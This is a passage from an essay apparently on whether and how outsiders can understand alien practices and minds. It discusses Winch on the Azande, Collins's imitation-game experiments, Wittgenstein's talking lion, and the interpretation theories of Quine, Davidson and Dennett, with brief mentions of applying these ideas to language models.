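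Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, explains that Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande understood ordinary cause and effect as well as Europeans do. He was therefore puzzled that such intelligent people could not see that their oracles did not work. He answered that their beliefs form a system in which some are the principles of witchcraft and others protect those principles by explaining away every failure.

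Evans-Pritchard also found what looked like a contradiction. The Azande believed that witchcraft is a substance in the body that sons inherit from their fathers. So if an autopsy finds it in one man, all the men in his line should be witches, and an autopsy that finds nothing should clear them all. He reported that the Azande could follow this reasoning but did not draw the conclusion and did not seem troubled.

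In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Winch argued that people who held a theory of witchcraft would care whether it contradicted itself, so the Azande's lack of concern suggested that perhaps they did not hold one. *Synopsis of Winch* quotes him as saying that the European who presses Zande thought towards a contradiction is the one "guilty of misunderstanding". Sharrock adds that, by Evans-Pritchard's own account, the Azande did not treat the oracle's answers as predictions to test. He thinks Evans-Pritchard chose the wrong comparison from European life, and that Zande magic is closer to a Christian's prayer for help, or a couple's distress at losing a wedding ring, than to a chemist's hypothesis.

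In *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, Dennis and Rooke use the term "Winch moment" for errors like this, in which an account brings in something the analysis did not need and then bases unwarranted claims on it. Here the unneeded item is the assumption that the oracle serves the same purpose as experiments in science. If Winch is right, Evans-Pritchard projected a European concept onto the oracle even though his observations were accurate. Winch did not dispute those observations and relied on them to make his case.

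### The charge of relativism

Many readers thought that Winch had made the Azande immune to criticism. If each practice has its own standards of what is real and rational, it seems that no outsider can say the oracle gives false answers. Kai Nielsen attacked a family of such views in *Wittgensteinian Fideism* (1967), including the thesis that no one can criticise a form of life as a whole. H. O. Mounce was more sympathetic to Wittgenstein, but in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a reply to Winch that borrows Winch's title, he too suspected that people had used the notion of a language game in ways Wittgenstein might not have accepted.

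This sort of relativism would make understanding impossible as well as criticism. If Zande standards were closed to outsiders, a European could at best record what the Azande do and attach European meanings to it. The argument from shared practice would then undermine anthropology as well as attempts to interpret bats.

Alasdair MacIntyre (1964), in *Is understanding religion compatible with believing?*, gave a reason to think the circle cannot be closed. Two people can share a concept and still disagree about some of the things it applies to. But if they disagreed in every judgement that used it, we could not say they shared it, because having a concept means being able to use it correctly. An interpreter who grasps a foreign concept must therefore agree with its users about at least some cases.

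MacIntyre also held that an interpreter has to rely on her own standards of rationality and may find a practice incoherent by those standards. He cited reports of Aboriginal Australians who carried a stick or stone that they treated as their soul, and who anointed themselves as they would anoint the dead if they lost it. He could make no coherent sense of carrying one's soul about. Winch answered with the case of a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair. If he loses it, he might feel guilty and ask her to forgive him, and we do not suppose that he has a mistaken theory about hair. Winch concluded that MacIntyre had drawn European standards too narrowly, since they already allowed for something like the Aboriginal practice.

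Winch denied that he was a relativist. He insisted that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of them, and he thought that the Azande do so in their own way, by using an oracle to distinguish people who really are bewitched from those who only seem to be. Sharrock explains that "real" gets its sense from a contrast, and that the contrast varies. A real banknote is not a forgery and a real leg is not an artificial one, and we check each in a different way. On Sharrock's reading, Winch could not have believed that only a society's own members can understand it, because his whole case consists in explaining a Zande practice to Europeans.

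Winch's critics often assumed that a language is a description of the world, so that people with different languages offer rival descriptions. Hertzberg reports Winch's reply to one of them, Roger Trigg. Someone who denies that pain exists must mean by "pain" what the rest of us mean, or he is not denying what we say. The two sides share a language but disagree about the world, so sharing a language cannot amount to sharing a theory.

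This deals with the claim that the Azande and the Europeans live in different worlds, but it does not protect the oracle from criticism. Azande consulted it about particular matters, such as who had made a relative ill. A European who fully understands the practice can still deny that a chicken's death carries any information about that. Lukes (1967) separated criteria of rationality that depend on context from universal ones. Whether an act counts as a proper consultation depends on Zande rules. But unless "yes" excluded "no" for the Azande as it does for us, we could not identify anything the oracle produced as an answer.

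Understanding the Azande at all therefore requires some agreement in judgement, and Winch suggests at the end of his article what makes that agreement possible. Every human society, he wrote, has to come to terms with birth, death and sexual relations, and these give an outsider a clue about where to look for the point of a strange institution. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, also stress that for Winch a practice such as magic or science has meaning only through its connections with the rest of human life, and that understanding the practice means seeing those connections. A European who has watched a child fall ill for no obvious reason already knows a good deal about why someone might consult an oracle.

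This explains well how anthropology is possible, but it relies on what all humans share. Winch offered it only for human societies, and it is unclear whether it applies to other agents, such as Wittgenstein's talking lion or the language models to which writers have recently applied the Azande debate.

### Taking part and being able to talk

While living among the Azande, Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of oracle poison and let the oracle decide the affairs of his household. He remarked that this was as satisfactory a way of running a home as any other he knew. Winch, who had never been among the Azande, thought Evans-Pritchard misunderstood the practice despite having taken part in it. If Winch's reading is the better one, taking part in a practice is neither sufficient nor necessary for comprehending it.

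Hertzberg argues that Winch never meant to prescribe participation as a method. An anthropologist cannot first communicate with people and then come to understand them, because she must already understand something to judge that she is communicating. Nor should she simply accept what people say about themselves. Hertzberg imagines a survey that measures racism by asking "Are you a racist?". A white supremacist might answer no because he considers his opinions plain fact, while someone appalled by racism might admit to traces of it in herself. Hertzberg thinks that people's understanding often shows better in how they disagree and correct themselves and one another. An outsider can look for such corrections, although she has to recognise them as corrections.

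The British sociologist Harry Collins has tried most directly to find out how far an interpreter must take part in a practice. He distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to carry out an activity, from interactional expertise, fluency in the language of those who do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time, without doing the work themselves. A specialist journalist may have it, or a manager who has spent years among engineers. They can join in a technical discussion, get the jokes and make sensible judgements about new cases, so their expertise is more than a memorised stock of phrases.

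Collins developed the idea partly in opposition to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who tied understanding closely to having a body and using it skilfully. One of Collins's examples was Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, yet she spoke fluently and intelligently about a world she knew largely from books that others had read to her. Collins concluded that an individual needs very little bodily experience to learn a community's language, but he also held that the language itself depends on the bodies of the community as a whole. Madeleine could learn to talk about tennis, for example, because other people have arms and play it.

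To test the idea, Collins and his colleagues Robert Evans, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall adapted the imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to two hidden players and tries to tell them apart. They published the results in 2006 as *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*. In their version all the players are human. One belongs to a certain group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. The judge also belongs to the group, so knows what to ask.

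In the colour experiment, a judge with normal colour vision questioned a person who also had it and a colour-blind person who pretended to. In the pitch experiment, the judge and one of the players had absolute pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it without a reference note, while the other player pretended to have it. Both pretenders lacked a perceptual ability, but colour-blind people grow up among people who see colours and talk about them all the time, whereas most people without absolute pitch have spent little time with people who have it.

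The researchers therefore predicted that judges choosing between two players would identify the colour-blind pretender only about half the time, no better than chance, but would usually catch the people who faked absolute pitch. The results followed this pattern. If the missing ability gave pretenders away, judges should have usually caught both groups. The contrast suggests that long immersion in the language made the difference, although the trials were small and the researchers regarded them as a proof of concept.

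In the physics test, Collins himself played the pretender. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists as a sociologist since 1972 but had never done their research. A physicist in the field set seven questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers. One question was whether a laser interferometer could detect an imaginary kind of wave that makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while the ring stays circular. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. As Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006, seven were unsure and the other two chose Collins.

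The two judges' choice of Collins does not show that he sounded more like a physicist than the physicist did, because two judges guessing at random would both have picked him one time in four. The seven judges who could not decide are more informative, since people in the field should find it easy to distinguish a physicist from a sociologist. But the test had only seven written questions, and these may not have been searching enough to reveal a difference. Collins also did not have to align a laser or take responsibility for a result.

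The physics test shows that someone can talk about physics like a physicist without having done any. But premise 3 requires only that the interpreter *could* take part, and Collins could presumably have trained as a physicist when he was young. The colour-blind players are a better test of the premise, because many of them could never learn to sort red from green by eye. If they do understand talk about colour, then an interpreter need not be capable of everything that the members of a practice do. The blind passenger who knows why her driver stopped at a red light is in a similar position.

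Yet colour-blind people take part in talk about colour every day. They ask whether a shirt matches a jacket, they call a green jumper brown, and others correct them. So the experiments refute premise 3 only if "taking part" means performing the central activity. If it also includes joining the conversation and accepting correction in it, the premise survives, and the results lend it some support, since the players the judges caught were those who had not lived with the relevant language. Premise 4 then becomes harder to establish. To show that humans share no practice with a system, one would have to show both that we cannot do what it does and that no conversation with it is possible in which each side could correct the other.

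The experiments also don't establish whether the players comprehended anything, since the judges saw only their answers. We readily assume that the colour-blind players' fluent answers come from understanding, because we know how they grew up and can see how they use the same words outside the laboratory. That assumption rests on all they share with the judges. They learned to speak as infants, in families, from people with bodies like their own, and they see shapes, shadows and movement much as everyone else does. They lacked one ability but otherwise lived human lives, so we cannot learn from the results how much more a player could lack before fluency became impossible or stopped being a sign of understanding.

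All of these pretenders also had access to a community that spoke a human language and would answer their questions. A zoologist who has spent thirty years with bats has been immersed in a different way, and may predict their flight better than anyone else alive. But she has not learned from bats what they would count as a wrong answer, and an imitation game testing whether she understands them would need a bat as the judge.

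## Wittgenstein's lion: would speech or a view of the inside help?

A zoologist studying bats has nobody to tell her when she has misunderstood them. An explorer in a country with an unknown language starts in much the same position. In section 206 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks when the explorer could say that the people there were giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to "shared human behaviour".

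### The explorer

Suppose the explorer hears one woman call out and sees another fetch water. The call looks like an order. If the second woman had scowled and stayed where she was, and the first had called again more loudly, it would have looked like a refused order. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, quotes a manuscript in which Wittgenstein says that we can recognise an order as an order only by the circumstances around it.

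Commentators disagree about who has to share the behaviour. Raatzsch, in *Philosophical Investigations 206*, sets out three readings. Eike von Savigny thinks only the people the explorer is watching need to share it with one another. Joachim Schulte thinks they must also share it with the explorer's own people, and Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take it to be common to all humanity. Raatzsch finds the last reading too strong for the passage, and thinks the text does not decide between the other two. If Savigny is right, an interpreter might be able to begin with animals very unlike her, as long as their behaviour was regular.

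Section 207 describes a country whose apparent language the explorer could not learn. The people go about ordinary human activities and seem to talk as they do so, and their behaviour makes sense to anyone watching. But the sounds they make have no regular connection with what they do. The sounds still matter, since gagging one of these people throws his actions into confusion, as it would with us. Wittgenstein concludes that there is "not enough regularity" to call this a language.

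Baker and Hacker find the example puzzling because people without speech could hardly carry on the usual human activities. Raatzsch deals with the puzzle by separating watching from learning. From a hillside, the explorer may think she sees one man give an order and another carry it out. She finds out that there was no order when she tries to give one herself and no sound works as an order.

According to section 207, then, something can be called a language only if its sounds are regularly connected with actions. An interpreter who records which sounds go with which activities is looking for something any language must have, so starting with correlations does not show that she is projecting.

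But the connection between speech and action need not hold sentence by sentence. Two people hanging out washing may be talking about a cousin's divorce. Rush Rhees, a pupil of Wittgenstein whom Sandis quotes, wrote that an utterance is connected with what the speakers are doing through its connection with the rest of their language. A table pairing each sound with the action that accompanied it would miss most of what people say.

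Wittgenstein does not claim in section 207 that a regular connection is sufficient, and section 200 suggests that it is not. There he imagines two people yelling and stamping in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game, and Raatzsch takes him to suggest that we would not be inclined to say so. Being able to map every stamp onto a chess move would not show that anyone was playing.

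A less exotic case is a rowing crew whose members grunt at every stroke. The grunts regularly accompany an action, and the crew might lose their timing if somebody gagged them. Yet the grunts need not be orders or reports. Wittgenstein's list in section 206 includes rebellion, which this case lacks. If a grunt were an order to pull, a rower could defy it, and the others could complain that he had. The record would contain only a grunt without a stroke, much as Hart's observer at the traffic signal saw only a car that did not stop.

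### Readings of the lion remark

Wittgenstein's best-known remark about the limits of understanding is "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." It comes from a text on the philosophy of psychology that his editors printed as the second part of the *Investigations*. *Speaking Lions* (1976) opens with the obvious objection that most of us wouldn't understand a lion that spoke Basque, but that we don't understand other Basque speakers either, and that people who know the language could understand the lion.

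Baker and Hacker read the remark as denying that a lion could talk at all. They argue that lions' natural behaviour limits them to forms of life too different from ours for their noises to count as speech. The talking lion in a fairy tale is really a human being in the shape of a lion.

Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, finds this plausible as a claim about lions but unlikely as a reading of Wittgenstein's sentence. Someone who thinks time travel is impossible would not express that by saying that if you could travel back in time, you could not reach the eighteenth century. The speaker would be supposing that you can travel back in time and denying only that you could reach that period. Similarly, Wittgenstein supposes that the lion can talk and says that we would still not understand it.

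Hanjo Glock allows the lion a language of complex growls and roars. He takes Wittgenstein to mean that we could never learn this language because lions live and behave in ways so alien to us. Schroeder objects that section 207 rules out a language we could not learn to understand, and that Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand the lion, not that we could not understand its language.

The first objection is too quick. As Savigny stresses, the people in section 207 lack a language because their sounds lack regularity, and the explorer's failure to learn one is only her evidence of this. A lion's roars might be regular and we might still be unable to understand them, for example if they depended on differences in scent that no human can detect. The second objection is not decisive either, since we also say "I can't understand him" of a man on a bad telephone line.

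Schroeder has better evidence in Wittgenstein's manuscripts. In an early version of the remark, Wittgenstein says in the next sentence that the lion becomes an enigma to us "through a certain kind of behaviour", so the lion's behaviour is what puzzles us. In another manuscript, he adds that even if someone expressed everything within him, we might not understand him. He then describes a person who gets angry for no reason we can see and is unmoved by what excites us. In a third, the remark immediately follows one about the phrase "I can't know what is going on in him". Wittgenstein calls this phrase a picture and says it expresses a conviction without giving the reasons for it.

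Schroeder argues that the lion stands for any creature whose conduct we find strange, so readers who find lions easy to understand can substitute another animal. Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in his mind. If that were right, a lion that put all its thoughts into words would stop being puzzling.

Schroeder tests this with the example of a male lion that takes over a pride and kills the male cubs its predecessor fathered. If this baffles us, hearing the lion announce what it was about to do would hardly help, because we would know what it was thinking but be just as puzzled about why it would do this.

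*Talking Lions* (Bifford and Moser, 2024) also defends the philosopher Steven Burns's reading of the remark as part of Wittgenstein's philosophy of psychology. The manuscripts make this reading much more convincing than one that treats the remark as a free-standing claim about animals.

### What God would see

Schroeder reads the lion remark as a variant of Wittgenstein's remark, in the same text, that God could not have seen whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. An omniscient God would know whom we meant, but he could not tell this from the words and images passing through our minds while we spoke.

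A woman might say "He's late again" and picture a man at a bus stop. The picture would fit her plumber and his twin brother equally well. She means the plumber because he promised to mend her boiler at nine, even if she isn't thinking of the promise or the boiler. Wittgenstein compared such a picture to an illustration in a story, from which we can learn little unless we know the story.

Schroeder describes someone proposing a game of chess to a partner who has come across several regional versions of the rules. If the partner asks which version he means, he can normally answer. But he was not reciting the rules to himself when he made the proposal, since nobody can run through all the rules of chess in three seconds. The partner can therefore learn which version he meant by asking him, but could not have learned it by looking into his consciousness at that moment.

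A defender of looking inside could reply that a complete inspection would cover the speaker's abilities as well as his passing thoughts. Schroeder himself holds that understanding is an ability, so perhaps God could find the chess player's ability and see which rules it fits. That might work, but only for an inspector who already knew what chess was. Wittgenstein says that the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it connect the words "Let's play a game of chess" with the rules. An inspector who had never come across any of these could describe the player's inner states in full without recognising any of them as knowledge of chess. Researchers who study the internal states of AI models face the same difficulty.

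### A lion that answers questions

Schroeder's lion only announces what it is about to do, but a creature that could talk could presumably also answer questions. We could ask it why it wants the cubs dead. Biologists usually explain such killings by the fact that lionesses who lose their cubs become fertile again sooner, so the new male can father his own. The lion might know nothing about this and say that it cannot bear the smell of another male's young, which would tell us more than the announcement did. We could then ask whether it would spare a cub that smelled right, and it could correct us if we had misunderstood.

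Schroeder himself holds that a person's reason for acting is what they can honestly offer to explain and justify what they did, so a lion that could talk could give us its reasons. His example is good evidence that a running commentary on the lion's thoughts would not be enough, but it does not rule out that a conversation would help.

The lion might answer everything it could and still leave us puzzled. Wittgenstein thought that this happens between human beings. Shortly before the lion remark, he describes arriving in a strange country with entirely strange traditions, where a visitor may master the language and still not understand the people. He adds that this is not because the visitor does not know what they are saying to themselves. We cannot "find our feet with them". In a note from July 1948, he gives the example of Europeans who might feel that they would never understand Englishwomen.

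More accurate predictions might not help the visitor. Wittgenstein suggests that we might learn from experience how a strange person will react and still not be able to follow him. Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman, Mr Lambert, puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress". He takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". Customers could soon predict all of this but would have no idea why he does it.

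Mr Lambert's behaviour is unreasonable, but the Englishwomen who puzzled Wittgenstein were presumably reasonable. Schroeder suggests that they puzzled him because he lacked affinity with them. If a man makes a bawdy joke and I find it merely childish, I may know exactly what he was trying to do and still be unable to join in. In this demanding sense, I understand someone only if I can imagine doing the same myself, which takes some agreement in taste and moral outlook.

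Comprehension, as defined at the outset, does not require affinity. A listener who finds a joke childish can still grasp that it was a joke and what was supposed to be funny about it. If comprehension did require affinity, nobody could comprehend a cruelty they would never commit.

### The words and the person

Sandis explains cases like the strange country by distinguishing between understanding a person's words and understanding the person. He writes that understanding a language means understanding a form of life, while understanding a person means understanding a whole life.

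He takes much of his evidence from Wittgenstein's friendship with the economist Piero Sraffa. When Sraffa's mother died in June 1949, Wittgenstein did not send condolences, and he then seemed to say that this was because her death meant nothing to him. Because the misunderstanding was about words, he could clear it up by explaining in a letter that he had put it very clumsily and had been trying to say that this was *not* the reason.

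In August Wittgenstein wrote to Sraffa that some people can hardly make themselves understood to each other, and that to see why, one has to consider how different their whole lives have been. He did not think more words could repair this kind of failure. He added that people mislead one another by looking so alike. If some looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, nobody would expect them to understand each other.

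The distinction also applies to a remark by Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". Every word is easy to understand. In a book on the remark, which Sandis discusses, the philosopher Jonathan Lear considers whether the chief meant it literally, in a sense that outsiders cannot begin to comprehend. Lear does not claim to know what the chief meant.

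According to Sandis, the barrier in such cases is biographical, not metaphysical or even biological. He also stresses that understanding comes in degrees and can be complete in one respect and absent in another. I may fully understand your politics but have no idea what you see in a certain musician. In his comic example from the television series *Futurama*, two aliens laugh at all the jokes in the sitcom *Friends*, but one then asks why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five.

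The lion remark is too sweeping if it means that we would understand nothing a lion said. Glock thinks that understanding an alien language requires shared perceptual capacities, needs and emotions, and that we would be unable to understand spherical Martians. But lions are much more like us than such Martians are. Sandis lists birth, death, sex, hunger and thirst among the things we share with other animals, and marriage and religion among those we do not. If a lion told us that it was hungry and that one of the zebras was limping, few of us would be puzzled. What it said about cubs would be harder to understand, and we might never understand some of the other things it said.

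This creates difficulties for the argument from shared practice. Wittgenstein and Sraffa shared a language, had known each other for years, and could correct what the other said. If Wittgenstein was right about how little they understood each other, a shared practice does not guarantee understanding. It may not be needed to begin understanding either, since the explorer in section 206 starts from behaviour she can recognise before she has joined in any practice with the people she is watching. Sandis thinks it would be bizarre if nobody could begin to understand another person without already sharing a form of life in the strong cultural sense.

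The explorer can soon do more than watch. When she tries out a word, the people around her can laugh, repeat it properly or hand her a tool she didn't mean to ask for. A talking lion could correct us too, and in doing so would begin to share a practice with us. Speech would therefore remove one of the main obstacles to understanding a real lion, which is that it cannot tell us when our account of its behaviour is wrong.

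## The case that all understanding is interpretation from outside

Wittgenstein's explorer starts by watching strangers whose language she does not know, and may end up talking with them. Some philosophers hold that we are all always in her starting position, even with our neighbours. They argue that what a person means must show in what he says and does and in the circumstances, because his interpreters have nothing else to go on. On this view, comprehension is successful interpretation from outside. A defender could accept the conclusion of the argument from shared practice, that we can interpret some systems only from outside, and reply that the same is true of Caesar, the Azande and our neighbours.

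### Quine's linguist

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine set out the problem in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test the guess, he works out which of the man's responses express agreement and which disagreement, then asks "Gavagai?" in different situations. The man might agree whenever he can see a rabbit and at no other time.

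The word "gavagai" might still mean "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because anyone who sees or points at a rabbit also sees or points at its parts and one of its stages. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate "is the same as". A rival who translates that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as" can keep "rabbit part" and fit the answers just as well.

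Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting accounts of what particular sentences mean. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. He argued that more evidence could not settle the conflict, because there is nothing beyond the speakers' dispositions for either manual to get right. He thought the same was true within one's own language, since I could in principle reinterpret my neighbour's word "rabbit".

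In practice, the linguist chooses "rabbit" because he himself divides the world into rabbits. Quine admitted this in a passage that Donald Davidson quotes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), writing that we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" when we understand or translate alien sentences. In this report's terms, Quine believed that all translation involves some external projection.

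### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson took over Quine's starting point but asked for more than a translation manual. He wanted to know how an interpreter could work out what a speaker means and believes when she starts out knowing neither, a problem he called radical interpretation. She could often work out what the speaker's words meant if she knew what he believed, and she could work out what he believed if she knew what his words meant. David Chalmers has since proposed a version of radical interpretation for AI systems.

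She therefore needs evidence that assumes neither. Davidson proposes that she begin with the sentences the speaker holds true. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, she may know that he holds a sentence true without knowing what truth it expresses. For example, I can see that a witness is swearing to a statement in Finnish without knowing what it means.

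Next she notes the circumstances in which he holds each sentence true and assumes that he is mostly right, which is the principle of charity. Her first guess at a sentence's meaning is then the conditions that she thinks are met just when he holds it true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* separates charity into a principle of correspondence, which concerns this fit between his beliefs and the world, and a principle of coherence, under which she looks for reasonable consistency among his beliefs.

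Once the interpreter has given the speaker's words provisional meanings, some of his beliefs will look false to her. She then has to decide whether he is mistaken or she has misread a word. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion tells you to look at that handsome yawl. The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast. He may have mistaken one for the other, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

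The finished theory states, in the interpreter's own language, the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. It might state that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Davidson adapted this form from the logician Alfred Tarski. Since the same words occur in many sentences, reinterpreting a word to make one belief true also changes other beliefs the interpreter attributes to the speaker.

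### Twenty utterances

In an invented example, an interpreter lodges with an old man in a village and hears him say "tavi" 20 times over a month. On 18 of these occasions, rain is falling. On the other two, the rain has stopped, the man is indoors with the shutters closed, and wet branches are dripping on the roof.

"Tavi" may mean that it is raining, in which case the man was right 18 times and twice mistook the dripping for rain. Or it may mean that water is falling on the house, whether from clouds or from trees, in which case he was right all 20 times. Both interpretations account for every utterance, the first by attributing two errors to him and the second by giving the word a wider meaning.

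Charity rules out many alternatives. If "tavi" meant that the sky was clear, the man would have been wrong at least 18 times about the weather outside his own door. But charity isn't enough to choose between rain and water. He would have 20 true beliefs if the word meant water and 18 if it meant rain. Davidson, however, allows for errors that the interpreter can explain, and anyone behind closed shutters might take dripping for rain. Had the man been standing in the yard looking up at the branches, that error would have been as hard to explain as your companion's mistake about the yacht, and water would have been the better interpretation.

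The count cannot be enough in any case, because the reading "something is happening" would also be true 20 times out of 20. To rule out that reading, the interpreter needs occasions on which the man rejects the sentence, and her record contains none. She also needs to know how often it rains. If it rained for nine-tenths of the month, she should expect 18 out of 20 even if the sentence had nothing to do with the weather.

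She can get better evidence by asking. On a dry afternoon she says "Tavi?" and the man shakes his head. The next time the branches drip, she opens the shutters so that he can look out. If he then takes the word back, that favours the rain interpretation, while repeating it favours the water interpretation. Even if he repeats it, she could keep "it is raining" by supposing that he believes trees make rain, though this would have to fit with whatever he says about trees and clouds. Davidson accepts that when others think differently from us, neither a general principle nor the evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts.

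Charity requires the interpreter to credit the speaker with beliefs that she herself thinks true. This can look like projection, but Davidson replies that she has no alternative. Until she has matched most of the speaker's sentences with conditions that make them true, she has no basis for calling anything he says a mistake. MacIntyre similarly argues that people who share a concept must agree about some of its applications.

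This is a good reply to someone who wants to interpret without making any assumptions, but it does not show that the assumption is correct for every creature we might interpret. Even if we must count an agent right in most matters to understand it, we may still fail to understand it. Davidson thinks that once a theory satisfies charity and the formal requirements, nothing more is possible or needed. But anyone who suspects that the old man means something else will want to know what opening the shutters would show.

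### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who counted himself and Davidson among Quine's followers, extended the outside view to anything whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as rational. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) compares three strategies of prediction. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of a thing's physical make-up, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how most of us know when an alarm clock will ring.

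To take the intentional stance towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its position and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. As a rule, we assume it believes all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as that someone the agent trusts has lied to it.

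Dennett illustrates the power of this method with a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, in effect, that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction only by calculating the path of every vehicle along the way, so the listener's success would seem miraculous to him.

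Dennett thinks the Martian would be missing something objective even if he could predict everything we did. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors in countless ways, with different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in much the same way to each. Someone who doesn't see what these movements have in common has missed a pattern in the world.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what makes such a pattern real. He prints frames of 900 black or white dots, which form alternating black and white bars with some random errors. Listing the colour of every dot transmits a frame exactly, but takes 900 bits. If the errors are few, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. A pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Attributing beliefs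 and desires compresses human behaviour similarly. We can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but predicting this by tracing light from the brick to his eyes and signals through his nerves would be hopeless.

Dennett concludes that to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. On this view, there is no further fact about what the system believes for projection to miss. The engineer who labelled a logger's shout "warning" need not wonder whether it is *really* a warning if that label belongs to the interpretation that best predicts what the loggers do. Projection can still go wrong by predicting badly. Dennett remarks that astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

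Two interpretations may also predict equally well. This did not trouble Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett finds that comparison too reassuring. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. Both predict well over the long run, and each treats his own failures as noise. But Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett says that even if Brown is right about this, Jones's interpretation may be as good overall, and no deeper fact need determine which of them describes her real beliefs.

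Most people would insist that there was a fact about what Ella wanted that week, however well the two men had predicted her behaviour over the years. Dennett can reply that anything she said or wrote about it would be more behaviour for them to interpret. But Brown and Jones would then be rather like Hart's observer at the traffic signal, who could treat a driver's protest as one more event to record. Their forecasts could be equally accurate on average even if one of them had badly misunderstood her about what mattered most.

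### Lecterns and thermostats

If successful prediction is all it takes to have beliefs, far too many things seem to have them. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern he is standing at as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that attributing these attitudes gains us nothing, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

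Dennett accepts that a thermostat counts as a believer, in a very small way. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough, and someone who knows nothing about its mechanism does learn something from this. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs, but we should not say that they are about heat. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so we can attribute to it only the belief that something is too high or too low.

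Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it eyes that can recognise shivering people, ears so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also let it choose its fuel and look for the cheapest supplier. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without being reorganised, and the number of interpretations that fit its internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is left for practical purposes, and we say that the thermostat has beliefs about the heat in this room. Dennett sees enormous differences of degree between the simple and improved versions, but no point at which real belief begins.

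He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that the longer a coded text is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both work. The old man's twenty utterances of one word are a very short text. An interpreter with several thousand sentences, in which "tavi" appeared alongside words for clouds, roofs and washing, would have far fewer workable readings to choose from.

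Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly sympathetic to Dennett, wanted a stricter test and proposed a unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat's switch closes through the same simple mechanism each time, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat adds no unity that the mechanism doesn't already provide.

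Bennett's condition is more useful to an interpreter than Dennett's sliding scale because it specifies what to look for. It also answers the complaint that Abel's maxim about cold and warmth fits a boiler as well as a neighbour. The neighbour may light a fire, put on a jumper or close a window, and the wish to be warm explains what these actions have in common. But meeting the condition shows only that there is a pattern of goals. An interpreter could recognise that an animal's movements all serve to get food and still know little about what any particular call means.

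### Could there be a scheme we cannot translate?

The outside view would fail completely for a creature whose meanings no interpreter could ever discover. Davidson argues that we cannot make sense of this possibility. Philosophers who accept it speak of conceptual schemes, which are different ways of organising experience or reality. Someone with one scheme may be unable to translate the thoughts of someone with another. Davidson treats having a scheme as having a language, so two people have different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language.

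He asks what would make something a language if nobody could translate it. One answer is that it organises the world. But we can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, and we could begin to translate a language that sorts the same shoes and shirts as ours. Saying that the language organises experience instead makes no difference, because anyone who organises experiences must pick out particular ones, such as losing a button or feeling warm.

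Another answer is that the alien language fits the facts or the evidence. Davidson argues that saying a theory fits all possible evidence just means that it is true. An alien scheme would therefore be largely true, but we could not translate it. He then denies that we understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. Tarski's test requires a theory of truth to match each sentence with a statement of when it is true, and for a foreign sentence, that statement must be a translation.

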